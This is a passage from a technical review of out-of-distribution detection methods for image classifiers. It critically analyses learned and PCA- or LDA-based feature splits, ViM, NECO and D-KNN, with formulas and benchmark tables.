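### Independence cross-entropy

Huang and colleagues took their training loss from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which addressed a different problem, classifiers that ignore changes any human would notice. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that is invertible all the way from the image to its outputs, with as many outputs as the image has numbers. The first C outputs are the logits, and the prediction doesn't use the rest. By running the network backwards, they could combine the logits of one image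 with the unused outputs of another and generate the picture that has both. On MNIST and ImageNet, the generated picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first.

Ordinary cross-entropy permits this because it only requires the logits to identify the class and doesn't limit the class information in the other outputs. On MNIST, a separate classifier trained on the unused outputs misclassified 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for the logits.

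Independence cross-entropy therefore adds an adversary, a second classifier D that predicts the label from v:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \operatorname{softmax}(u)_y + \log D_{\phi}(v)_y\right]$$

Here θ is the weights of the invertible network and φ is the weights of the adversary. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the logits. The second is the log of the probability the adversary assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts φ to raise this term and θ to lower it. For ten classes, the term is close to 0 when the adversary gives the correct class a probability near 1, and log 0.1 ≈ −2.3 when it gives every class the same probability. If the adversary's training keeps pace with the invertible network's, it can always return to equal probabilities, so the invertible network can't keep the term below −2.3 for long by making the adversary confidently wrong.

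The adversary gives only a lower bound on I(v; y), and Jacobsen and colleagues show that this bound is tight only when the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. A poor adversary can therefore do no better than chance while v still contains plenty of class information, so they recommend checks after training, such as testing whether a more powerful classifier can predict y from v.

Their own check on MNIST gives only weak support to their conclusion that the loss removed most of the label information from v. A classifier trained afresh on v had a test error of 27.70%, while guessing gives an error of about 90%. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, implies that v still held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit.

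The loss worked fairly well for its original purpose. In one test, Jacobsen and colleagues added to each training digit a pixel whose position revealed the class, then left the pixel out of the test images. An invertible network trained with ordinary cross-entropy misclassified 57.09% of the test images, and the same architecture trained with the new loss misclassified 34.73%. In a second version, the background texture revealed the class during training but was random at test time, and the new loss reduced the error from 73.71% to 59.99%. They assume in their theory that u and v have no joint effects of the coin-flip kind, and they added a likelihood term that pushes the two parts towards independence.

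### Splitting the features of a frozen classifier

Huang and colleagues apply the loss to features instead of images. They train a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 and freeze it, so each image has a fixed vector z of 640 numbers. They then train a four-layer invertible residual network that takes z as input. Each layer maps its input h to h + g(h), and is invertible if g always shrinks distances. To recover the input, one takes the layer's output as the first estimate, then repeatedly computes a new estimate by subtracting g of the latest one from the output. These estimates converge to the original input.

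The first ten outputs of this network form u and act as logits. The other 630 form v, and the adversary is a linear classifier on v. Huang and colleagues then compute a Mahalanobis distance M on each part and weight the two equally. With the sign convention used so far, the score is

$$S = -\tfrac12 M(u) - \tfrac12 M(v)$$

Freezing the classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but limits what the split can achieve. This map can only rearrange the information that remains in z, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues' network preserved everything in the image. The loss also covers only the first two conditions, since it has no term that enforces the independence of u and v within a class.

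Judged by accuracy, the separation looks almost complete. A classifier using u labelled 96.12% of images correctly, and one using v labelled 11.2% correctly, where guessing gives 10%. The detection results below are AUROC in percent, averaged over five models. The mixture values for the plain and marginal distances are the means of their AUROCs on the two separate OOD sets, because this mean equals the AUROC on an even mixture.

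| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 97.96 | 75.75 | 86.9 |
| Marginal | 96.07 | 60.10 | 78.1 |
| Relative | 95.43 | 90.97 | 93.20 |
| PCA split, both parts | – | – | 93.92 |
| Learned split, both parts | 98.41 | 89.95 | 94.18 |

Huang and colleagues say that decomposing the features can greatly improve uncertainty estimation. That claim is fair against the plain distance, which the learned split beats by more than 7 points on the mixture. But the relative distance trails the learned split by only 1 point and needs no extra network. That gap comes entirely from SVHN, since the relative distance is still better on CIFAR-100.

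The gain over the PCA split is just 0.26 points. Huang and colleagues don't report the spread across the five models, so we can't tell whether such a small difference would hold for another five. The gain was also measured with only one training set. They presented the work as a poster at a 2021 NeurIPS workshop on Bayesian deep learning, and the evidence for the learned map is about as strong as one would expect at that stage.

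### What the linear adversary can detect

A linear classifier can detect class information in v only if the class means differ, so its 11.2% accuracy does not rule out other kinds of class information. Suppose the classes are equally common and the classifier is trained with cross-entropy, starting with all its weights at zero. The initial gradient for class c is then proportional to the difference between the mean of v in that class and the overall mean. If every class has the same mean, all these gradients are zero. Because the loss is convex in the weights, zero weights then minimize it, and the classifier learns nothing.

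A linear adversary at its optimum can therefore show only that the class means of v agree. Suppose two equally common classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 along one axis. The linear adversary stays at chance, while a rule based on distance from the mean labels about 74% of points correctly. The linear adversary also stays at chance if v contains both coins from the earlier example, even though together they completely determine the label.

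Differences in spread are a realistic worry. Linderman and colleagues found that giving each CIFAR-10 class its own covariance improved near-OOD detection slightly, which suggests the classes aren't all the same shape. An adversary with a couple of hidden layers could look for this kind of information. Jacobsen and colleagues' fresh three-layer classifier found a lot of it on MNIST.

The same criterion, equal class means, determines which directions cancel in the relative distance. So v is roughly the part that the relative distance ignores, and the learned split puts it back. This would explain why, in the table, the learned split does about 3 points better than the relative distance on SVHN and 1 point worse on CIFAR-100.

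### Why the sum differs from the plain distance

This equally weighted sum may simply rebuild the plain distance, depending on the map. Huang and colleagues describe the map's residual functions as linear. If so, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the four layers together amount to one invertible matrix (plus a constant, if the layers have biases). The map then cannot use the non-linear trick from the coin example, and its label-predictive part is ten linear functions of z, the same form as the classifier's own logits.

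An invertible linear map leaves the full Mahalanobis distance unchanged. To compare that distance with the sum, write an input's offset from a class mean as (p, q), where p belongs to u and q to v. Let A and D be the within-class covariances of the two parts, and B the covariance between them. The full squared distance is

$$p^\top A^{-1}p + (q-B^\top A^{-1}p)^\top (D-B^\top A^{-1}B)^{-1}(q-B^\top A^{-1}p)$$

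The second term measures how far q lies from the value that p predicts. When B is zero, p doesn't help predict q, so the term reduces to $q^\top D^{-1}q$ and the full distance is exactly the sum of the two parts. The factor of one half doesn't affect any ranking.

The parts of a perfect linear split are independent within each class, so B would be zero and the split would have scored the same as the plain distance. If the map is linear, the learned split's improvement must come from the split being imperfect, from extra scaling, or from numerical error in the covariance estimates.

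The simplest candidate explanation is correlation between the parts, which may also explain the PCA split's gain. Suppose p and q are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Under the full distance, the offset (1, −1) has a squared length of 20, because the two coordinates nearly always move together in ID data. Under the sum of the separate distances, it has a squared length of 2. The offset (1, 1) also gets 2 under the sum, but only about 1.05 under the full distance. Ignoring such correlations can help when they are noisy or badly estimated.

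It is less clear whether Huang and colleagues applied extra scaling to the detection score. They describe standardising only for another measure, a distance between whole datasets, and their formula for the detection score doesn't include it. Standardising would make a large difference. For well-behaved Gaussian features, the squared distance for v, over 630 coordinates, has a standard deviation of about 35, against 4.5 for u, over ten. Without standardising, v therefore contributes nearly eight times as much variation to the sum as u does.

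If the map were non-linear, the distance in the new coordinates would differ from the one in z, and a perfect split could beat the plain distance. The gain would come from features that fit a Gaussian better, so a single distance over all 640 new coordinates would do just as well as the sum. Huang and colleagues could test this by reporting that single distance.

### A second network for the leftover information

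A frozen classifier may already have discarded features that would expose an OOD input. To address this, Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a second network on the same ID images. In their example, a classifier recognizes dogs by the head alone. It would make a confident prediction for an OOD picture with something like a dog's head, but a second network that uses the body might give a different result.

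Their second representation isn't label-irrelevant, since they train it to predict the label too. They call it weakly label-related. Let d be the first network's representation of an image and m the raw output of the second network. The second representation is then

$$c = m - \varepsilon\left(\Sigma d + (m^\top d)\,m\right)$$

where Σ is the covariance of the first network's representations and ε is small, usually 0.001. The formula comes from averaging many vectors scattered around m, with slightly less weight on those that resemble d. Training minimises cross-entropy on c. For a new image, Zhao and Cao average the class probabilities from c and d and use the largest average as the score, so there are no separate scores for the two parts.

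They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class dataset, and tested on eight OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose from 78.7% with maximum softmax probability to 81.9% with their method. The best of the other detectors that used the same trained classifier, a version of Mahalanobis distance summed over layers, reached 79.9%. On Mini-ImageNet, average AUROC rose from 75.2% to 76.9%. The method needs no OOD data, but it doubles the number of networks to train and run.

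The gain probably doesn't come from separating two kinds of information. With ε = 0 the method is an ordinary ensemble of two networks, and averaging independent networks improves OOD detection anyway. Zhao and Cao found that ensembles of five networks came close to their two, which favours their method for a given number of networks. But replacing Σ with the identity or a random matrix never lowered average AUROC below 80.7%, so the exact form of the correction matters little. Their loss also doesn't measure how different c and d become. Each network alone detected OOD inputs about equally well, as one would expect from two members of a diverse ensemble.

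### Moving OOD features out of the class subspace

One can also fix the label-predictive part in advance and train the classifier so that the features of OOD inputs lie outside it. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the label-predictive part as the span of the last layer's weight vectors. Under neural collapse, the features of each class line up with that class's weight vector. Most networks have many more feature dimensions than classes, so there is room for OOD features at right angles to all the weight vectors.

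This requires examples of OOD inputs during training. For CIFAR, Wu and colleagues use 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR itself came from. For ImageNet they use part of a larger version of the dataset. With all vectors scaled to length one, the separation loss for an OOD feature z is its average absolute cosine with the C weight vectors:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lvert z^\top w_i\rvert$$

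This loss is zero when z is orthogonal to every weight vector. A clustering loss, $-z^\top w_y$, pulls each ID feature towards the weights of its own class. Wu and colleagues add both losses to ordinary cross-entropy and to an older loss called outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on OOD examples. At test time, the score is the maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine.

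The table compares outlier exposure alone with the full method. Each cell gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent, averaged over five OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. Spare dimensions are the feature dimensions left over if the class weights span as many as possible.

| Training set and network | Spare dimensions | Outlier exposure | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 40-2 | 118 | 3.36 / 99.02 | 2.49 / 98.93 |
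| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 40-2 | 28 | 37.77 / 92.21 | 29.47 / 94.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 40-1 | 0 | 46.41 / 89.04 | 44.26 / 89.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,048 | 59.66 / 83.89 | 56.73 / 84.62 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0 | 57.51 / 84.92 | 56.88 / 85.13 |

Most of the benefit comes from training on OOD examples. On the CIFAR-10 network, the energy score had an FPR95 of 35.69% before this training, and outlier exposure alone lowered it to 3.36%. That left little for the separation loss to improve, and AUROC fell slightly. The gain is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the separation and clustering losses together lowered FPR95 by 8.3 points, from 37.77% to 29.47%. The separation loss alone lowered it to 33.30%, about half of that gain, while the clustering loss alone raised it to 39.91%.

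All the CIFAR test sets in these averages are far-OOD, so the 8.3 points don't measure performance on inputs like CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier. The ImageNet average includes two sets that Wu and colleagues count as near-OOD. On Places, the harder of the two, the full method lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 from 70.36% to 68.46%.

The two networks with no spare dimensions gain little. This is expected, because when the weights span the whole feature space, no non-zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. But spare dimensions don't guarantee a large gain. ResNet-50 has more than a thousand, yet its FPR95 improves by only 3 points, much less than that of the CIFAR-100 network, which has 28 spare dimensions.

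Wu and colleagues also measured where unseen OOD features end up. The average cosine between these features and the weights of the predicted class was 0.32 after outlier exposure alone and almost exactly zero after the full method. For ID features, it was 0.79 after outlier exposure and 0.75 after the full method. The distance of OOD features from the span of the weights was 0.83 after outlier exposure and rose only to 0.86 with the full method, so outlier exposure had already moved them most of the way out. ID features also moved away from the span, from a distance of 0.19 in the original classifier to 0.43 after the full training, so the method is far from cleanly separating ID features inside the span from OOD features outside it.

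The extra term in the test score adds little because its values are so small. Under full neural collapse, an ID feature has a cosine of 1 with its own class's weights and −1/(C−1) with each of the others, so its average absolute cosine is 2/C. That is 0.2 for ten classes, 0.02 for a hundred and 0.002 for a thousand, while the softmax probability can vary over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found the combined score only slightly better than the softmax probability alone. So detection after this training still relies mainly on the logits, and the label-irrelevant part gets no score of its own.

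## Can the split be found from variance alone?

A split by principal component analysis (PCA) did almost as well as Huang and colleagues' learned split, and it needs no extra network or class labels. The PCA split uses the directions along which the training features vary most as the label-predictive part, or principal subspace, and everything at right angles to them as the label-irrelevant part, or residual subspace.

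### Why variance can stand in for class information

PCA starts from Σ₀, the covariance of all training features around their overall mean μ₀. The eigenvectors of Σ₀ are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. If the columns of V are the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, then

$$z-\mu_0 = VV^\top(z-\mu_0) + (I-VV^\top)(z-\mu_0)$$

The first term is the principal part and the second is the residual. No other d-dimensional subspace leaves a smaller average squared residual on the training set.

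This calculation doesn't use the labels, so class information can enter only through the variances. The total covariance is Σ₀ = Σ + B, where Σ is the within-class covariance and B is the covariance of the class means. Neural collapse shrinks Σ towards zero but not B, so in the limit the top C − 1 components span the centred class means exactly.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 come fairly close to this. Nine directions were enough for classification in Kamoi and Kobayashi's networks. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 times as much variance in the principal subspace of a Wide ResNet 28-10 as in the residual subspace, which puts about 97% of the variance in nine of 640 directions.

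### When variance misleads

How well a direction separates the classes depends on the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, but PCA ranks directions by the sum of the two. Suppose one direction has a within-class variance of 4 and a between-class variance of 0, and another has a within-class variance of 0.1 and a between-class variance of 0.9. The second separates the classes far better, but PCA ranks it below the first because its total variance is 1 and the first's is 4.

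The ranking also depends on the scale of the features. If we multiply one feature by ten and divide its weights in W by ten, every logit stays the same, but the feature's variance grows a hundredfold, which may move it into the principal subspace. Whitening with Σ₀ makes the variance equal in every direction, so PCA can no longer rank the directions.

Variance should be especially unreliable for finding the split when the features were not trained to separate the classes. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* reports results for DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. With ImageNet as the ID set, a PCA-based score called NECO reached an average AUROC of 46.97%, while Mahalanobis distance reached 91.57% on the same network. The two methods differ in more than the choice of subspace, but the features clearly contained information that NECO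 did not capture.

Even when a classifier's features collapse on the training images, they may not collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* also reports settings where stronger collapse on the training set came with worse test performance, so training for longer is not a safe way to separate the two parts more clearly.

### ViM turns the residual into a logit

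Logits can miss an input that is unusual only in the residual subspace. *ViM* (virtual-logit matching; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by adding an extra logit computed from the residual.

They first move the origin of the feature space to

$$o = -W^{+}b$$

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. With z′ = z − o, the logits become Wz′ and the bias disappears. This is exact if there are at least as many features as classes and the rows of W are linearly independent. For a ViT-B/16 with 768 features and 1,000 classes, it is generally only the best least-squares approximation.

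The principal subspace is spanned by the d directions with the largest average squared projection of z′ over the training set. This is PCA around o instead of the mean. If all the classes lie far from o on the same side, the direction towards them can enter the principal subspace even if the classes don't differ along it. Wang and colleagues use d = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and d = 512 for the others, and performance changed little over a wide range of d.

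The residual is r = (I − VVᵀ)z′, and its length gives the virtual logit:

$$\ell_0 = \alpha\lVert r\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average largest logit}}{\text{average residual length}}$$

Both averages come from training images. If the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual length is 4, α is 10/4 = 2.5, so a residual of length 6 gives a virtual logit of 2.5 × 6 = 15. Softmax over all C + 1 logits then assigns a probability to the virtual class, and a high probability marks the input as OOD.

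The softmax makes no difference to detection. The odds of the virtual class are $e^{\ell_0}/\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, so ranking inputs by its probability is the same as ranking them by

$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c} - \alpha\lVert r\rVert$$

with higher scores for more ID-like inputs. ViM is therefore the energy score minus a weighted residual length. The energy term still uses the whole feature vector, because the rows of W need not lie in the principal subspace.

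Wang and colleagues chose α to give the two terms equal importance. This α equalises the terms' averages, but detection depends on how much each term varies. If the largest logit typically varies by 3 around its average and the scaled residual by only 1, the logits still dominate. The choice worked well in practice, and none of the other multiples of α they tried improved the results overall.

They tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet. The figures are AUROC in percent.

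| Score | Textures | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.09 | 63.59 | 84.77 | 84.47 | 78.48 |
| Residual length | 97.66 | 81.57 | 80.58 | 76.76 | 84.14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.33 | 80.37 | 83.10 | 85.70 | 86.62 |
| ViM | 98.92 | 83.87 | 91.54 | 89.30 | 90.91 |

ViM beats both of its components on every set, so the two components detect partly different inputs. The average residual length was 8.16 on Textures, 5.16 on ImageNet-O, 5.04 on OpenImage-O and 4.65 on iNaturalist. The residual score's AUROC follows the same order. Adding the residual helped least on iNaturalist, where two other detectors beat ViM. It helped most on ImageNet-O, where the logits alone do badly because the images were selected to fool detectors.

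On a ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 96.23% for ViM, 96.02% for Mahalanobis distance and 94.90% for energy. ViM's strong 2022 result doesn't carry over to every classifier. On a ResNet-50, *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured an average of 85.83% for ViM and 86.17% for energy. ViM was almost 11 points better than energy on Textures but worse on the other three sets.

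### Dividing the residual by the feature's length

Guan and colleagues also asked why the residual alone can work so poorly. On the ResNet-50, its length barely separated ImageNet from the OOD sets. They wrote it as

$$\lVert (I-VV^\top)(z-\mu_0)\rVert = \lVert z-\mu_0\rVert \sin\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the centred feature and the principal subspace. ID features lay at smaller angles, as expected, but they were also longer. For example, an ID feature of length 20 at 30 degrees has a residual of length 10. An OOD feature of length 12 at 50 degrees has one of only 9.2, even though it points much further away from the subspace.

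This may also explain a result in *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023). With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the residual length scored 45.99% on CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than guessing.

Guan and colleagues therefore divide the residual length by the length of z and use the result q to scale down the energy:

$$S = (1-q)\,\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

On the ResNet-50, this raised average AUROC from 86.17% to 88.81% and lowered FPR95 from 58.41% to 49.50%. Most of the reduction in FPR95 came from Textures, where it fell from 53.72% to 29.33%. On Places, it fell by less than a point. The correction helped more when combined with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large features before computing the energy, lowering average FPR95 from 31.43% to 18.66%, with large reductions on all four sets. Guan and colleagues note that q alone separates ID from OOD inputs only weakly.

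NECO measures the principal part instead, as a share of the feature's length, and multiplies it by the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{NECO}} = \frac{\lVert V^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}\,\max_c \ell_c$$

If both methods use the same subspace and origin, the square of NECO's ratio is 1 − q², so the two ratios contain the same information but change the score by different amounts. When q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, Guan and colleagues' factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while NECO's falls only from 0.995 to 0.866.

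Ben Ammar and colleagues justify their score by observing that the mean of the OOD features becomes closer to orthogonal to the ID class means as training progresses. They prove that under ideal collapse with exact orthogonality, the ratio is zero for the OOD mean, but they acknowledge that it need not be zero for every OOD input. Two OOD features could lie inside the principal subspace in opposite directions and still average to zero.

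On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, NECO had an average FPR95 of 27.51%, compared with 33.13% for the largest logit alone and 29.46% for ViM. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO's AUROC was higher than the largest logit's on SVHN (88.57% versus 77.24%) but lower on CIFAR-10 (70.26% versus 75.44%). The residual evidently helps more in detecting house numbers than unfamiliar objects photographed in a familiar style.

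### Changing the covariance for each input

*Dynamic Covariance Calibration* keeps the Mahalanobis distance but changes its covariance matrix for each input. It scales the features to length one, uses PCA to find the input's residual f, and subtracts ffᵀ from the within-class covariance Σ. It then uses the new matrix to compute the distance to each class mean. Unlike ViM, it needs class labels to compute the class means and Σ.

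The stated aim is to make the distance more sensitive to deviations along f. The algebra shows a different effect. Write e for the offset from a class mean and p = fᵀΣ⁻¹f for the squared length of f in Mahalanobis units. The standard formula for the inverse of such a matrix gives

$$e^\top(\Sigma-ff^\top)^{-1}e = e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e - \frac{(e^\top\Sigma^{-1}f)^2}{p-1}$$

When p is below 1, the last term increases the distance, as intended. But in the ImageNet measurements p is far above 1, so the term reduces the distance. If the offset consisted of f alone, its squared distance would fall from p to about −1. The adjustment therefore removes most of what the input's own residual contributes to the distance. This could help by removing noise, as dropping label-irrelevant directions does. The residual's size still has some influence, because a longer residual in a unit-length vector leaves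 a shorter principal part.

How much PCA helps depends heavily on the classifier. On a ResNet-50, restricting the adjustment to the residual subspace raised average AUROC from 81.88% to 87.43%. On a ViT, the same change raised it only from 94.24% to 94.27%, which matches ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

### D-KNN searches for neighbours in each part

ViM and NECO combine a measure of the residual with the logits. Peng and colleagues' D-KNN (dual-space k-nearest neighbours) instead computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part and combines the two distances.

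1. Scale every feature vector to length one, and compute the mean μ of the scaled training features.
2. Run PCA on them. For CIFAR-10, keep C − 1 = 9 components. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, keep enough components to retain 95% of the variance.
3. Project the offset from μ onto each subspace, add μ back, and scale the result to length one again.
4. In each part, find the distance to the k-th nearest training vector.
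5. Standardise each distance, using the mean and standard deviation of the same distance among training images.
6. Add the two standardised distances with weights α and 1 − α.

If P = VVᵀ, ẑ is the scaled feature and φ scales a vector to length one, then step 3 produces

$$z_p = \varphi\big(P(\hat z-\mu)+\mu\big), \qquad z_r = \varphi\big((I-P)(\hat z-\mu)+\mu\big)$$

Adding μ back preserves information about the residual's size. Scaling the residual alone to length one would keep only its direction. With μ added, a tiny residual leaves the vector close to μ's direction, and a larger one turns the vector further away. But the two vectors are no longer at right angles, because both contain μ.

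The final score, in which higher values mean more OOD-like, is

$$S = \alpha\,\frac{s_p-m_p}{\sigma_p} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{s_r-m_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here s_p and s_r are the distances from step 4, and the m's and σ's are the training means and standard deviations. Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5 throughout. The standard deviations come from images the network has already fitted. If new ID images scatter more in the residual subspace than training images do, σ_r is too small and the residual gets more weight than intended.

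### What hides the residual from an ordinary distance

Peng and colleagues' explanation is that most of the variance lies in the principal subspace, so an ordinary distance hides a small anomaly in the residual. This can happen. Suppose an ID image's distance to its neighbours averages 0.3 in the principal part, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.05 in the residual, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An OOD image has the same principal distance of 0.3 but a residual distance of 0.10. By Pythagoras, its total distance is 0.316, against 0.304 for a typical ID image, a negligible difference given the spread of about 0.1. In the residual alone, its distance is five standard deviations above average.

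They measure the problem by the ratio of principal to residual variance, and report 28.27 for CIFAR-10 and 490.42 for CIFAR-100. However, most of the principal variance in a collapsed network lies between classes. An image's nearest neighbours usually belong to one class, so moving the classes further apart would raise the ratio without changing the distances to those neighbours. The relevant variance is the spread within each class. The two ratios also aren't comparable, because keeping 95% of the variance, as D-KNN does for CIFAR-100, gives a ratio of about 19, not 490.42.

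Ideal collapse would remove the problem. If all the training features of a class sat at one point and new ID images landed there too, the distances from those images to their nearest neighbours would be zero. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search would then detect any displacement, however small.

### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Peng and colleagues also offer a proof that D-KNN's detection error vanishes under neural collapse. They assume that the standard deviation σ of the ID scores tends to zero, while the average OOD score stays at least Δ above the average ID score. With a threshold halfway across that gap, Chebyshev's inequality gives

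$$P(\text{ID input flagged}) \le \frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

which tends to zero with σ.

The bound follows from the assumption alone, and the proof uses no property of the two subspaces. Any score, including the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance that D-KNN is meant to improve on, would satisfy the same bound if its ID values shrank to a point and the gap stayed fixed. The standardisation doesn't help either, since shifting and rescaling a single score leaves its ranking unchanged.

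The proof also bounds only how often the detector rejects ID inputs, not how often it accepts OOD inputs. Suppose 90% of OOD inputs have exactly the average ID score and the other 10% score 10Δ higher. The average gap is Δ, as the theorem requires, but the detector accepts 90% of the OOD inputs however small σ becomes.

### MNIST and the role of the network

D-KNN's clearest gain is on MNIST, with a Wide ResNet 28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, where it lowered FPR95 from 31.3% with ordinary nearest neighbours to 2.3%. Peng and colleagues say this resolves a "simplicity paradox", in which detectors catch subtle OOD inputs but miss simple ones such as digits. However, the energy score, which is computed from the logits, had an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same network. The logits were therefore already enough to detect the digits, and the problem was in the distances computed on the features.

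The pattern changes with the network. These are the FPR95 values on MNIST, in percent, for three networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbours | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 0.01 | 31.3 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-101 | 62.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 19.1 | 83.5 | 54.9 |

On the DenseNet, the energy score fails and ordinary nearest neighbours does best. D-KNN is never the best or the worst of the three. Whether a score misses simple images seems to depend on the combination of score and network, so the first row doesn't support a general rule about simple images.

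Across all seven OOD sets, D-KNN lowered the Wide ResNet's average FPR95 from 36.8% to 26.7%. About 70% of that reduction came from MNIST and EMNIST, a similar set that includes handwritten letters. On the other five sets, the average fell from 40.6% to 36.5%. All seven sets are far-OOD, so these results don't show how well D-KNN detects unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-like photographs.

Some of the comparisons overstate the method's advantage. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues name energy as the best baseline, with an average FPR95 of 23.3% against 17.5% for D-KNN, but ViM reached 18.4% in the same comparison. On CIFAR-100, they report an average AUROC of 67.6% for ViM, whereas Guan and colleagues obtained 87.37% with the same architecture. Five of the seven OOD sets are the same. Even if ViM had scored 100% on Guan and colleagues' other two, it would have averaged about 82% on the shared five,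 against 65% in Peng and colleagues' results. This gap might come from differences in training, but it makes ViM an uncertain baseline.

Peng and colleagues also test corrupted CIFAR-100 images as a stand-in for faulty sensors. They highlight a rise in AUROC under Gaussian noise from 79.7% with maximum softmax probability to 94.9% with their method, but ordinary nearest neighbours already reached 93.4%. A noisy photograph of a known class also isn't OOD in the sense used in the other tests.

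### ImageNet

The improvement is smaller on ImageNet. The table compares ordinary nearest neighbours with D-KNN on a ResNet-50, showing FPR95 and AUROC in percent in each cell.

| OOD set | Nearest neighbours | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 62.6 / 84.9 | 47.0 / 90.8 |
| SUN | 72.1 / 79.4 | 66.8 / 81.3 |
| Places | 80.0 / 73.6 | 74.8 / 76.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 65.9 / 82.3 | 63.1 / 83.9 |
| NINCO | 42.5 / 86.1 | 40.5 / 89.1 |
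| Textures | 11.9 / 97.2 | 15.9 / 95.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 64.9 / 84.0 | 74.5 / 79.1 |
| Average | 57.1 / 83.9 | 54.6 / 85.2 |

Peng and colleagues compared eleven methods, and D-KNN had the highest average AUROC by 0.2 points. They also claim that D-KNN had the best average FPR95, but ReAct reached 53.6%.

D-KNN's two losses are on Textures and ImageNet-O, the sets where the residual helped ViM most on BiT. Its largest gain is on iNaturalist, where the residual helped ViM least. One would expect the opposite if D-KNN worked by amplifying a hidden residual signal, though the comparison is only suggestive because the networks differ.

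The best value of α suggests the same. Peng and colleagues found that α between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best on ImageNet. They describe this as giving the residual more weight, but α multiplies the principal distance in their formula, so values above 0.5 give the residual less weight. D-KNN also searches for neighbours separately in each part and adds the distances, whereas an ordinary search adds their squares. Either change could improve detection even if the residual contained no special information. Scoring a split into two random subspaces in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from PCA.

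## Can class labels define the split without training another network?

PCA can put a direction in the label-predictive part just because the features vary a lot along it. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, instead uses the class labels to rank directions by how well they separate the classes. It needs only the class means and a covariance matrix, so it doesn't require training a second network.

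### The Fisher ratio

Along a direction w, the class means have variance $w^\top B w$ and the features vary around their class means with variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, where B and Σ are the between-class and within-class covariances. Textbooks usually write LDA with the between-class scatter and the within-class scatter, which are the same matrices multiplied by the number of training images. That number cancels in the Fisher ratio:

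$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top B\,w}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

LDA finds discriminants, the directions with the largest Fisher ratios. In the earlier example, PCA ranked a direction with a variance of 4 within classes and 0 between them above one with a variance of 0.1 within and 0.9 between. Their Fisher ratios are 0 and 9, so LDA ranks the second direction higher. Multiplying one feature by ten doesn't change the largest ratios, because dividing that feature's weight in w by ten gives the same projection.

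Setting the gradient of J to zero gives

$$B\,w=\lambda\,\Sigma\, w$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with a matrix on both sides. Multiplying on the left by $w^\top$ shows that λ equals J(w), so sorting the solutions by eigenvalue also sorts them by Fisher ratio.

The total covariance is Σ + B, so the ratio of total to within-class variance is J + 1, which is largest for the same w as J. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) uses this to compare LDA with PCA. Both maximise the total variance along w, but PCA fixes the length of w while LDA fixes the within-class variance along it. Depending on the shape of the classes, the two methods can choose the same direction or perpendicular ones.

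### What whitening does to the problem

If we first whiten the features with the within-class covariance, so that $x=\Sigma^{-1/2}z$, the denominator of the Fisher ratio becomes the squared length of the direction. Maximizing the ratio is then an ordinary eigenvalue problem for the covariance of the whitened class means, and the discriminants are the directions in which these means spread most. These are the same axes as in the analysis of the relative distance, where $b_i$ is the Fisher ratio along axis $i$.

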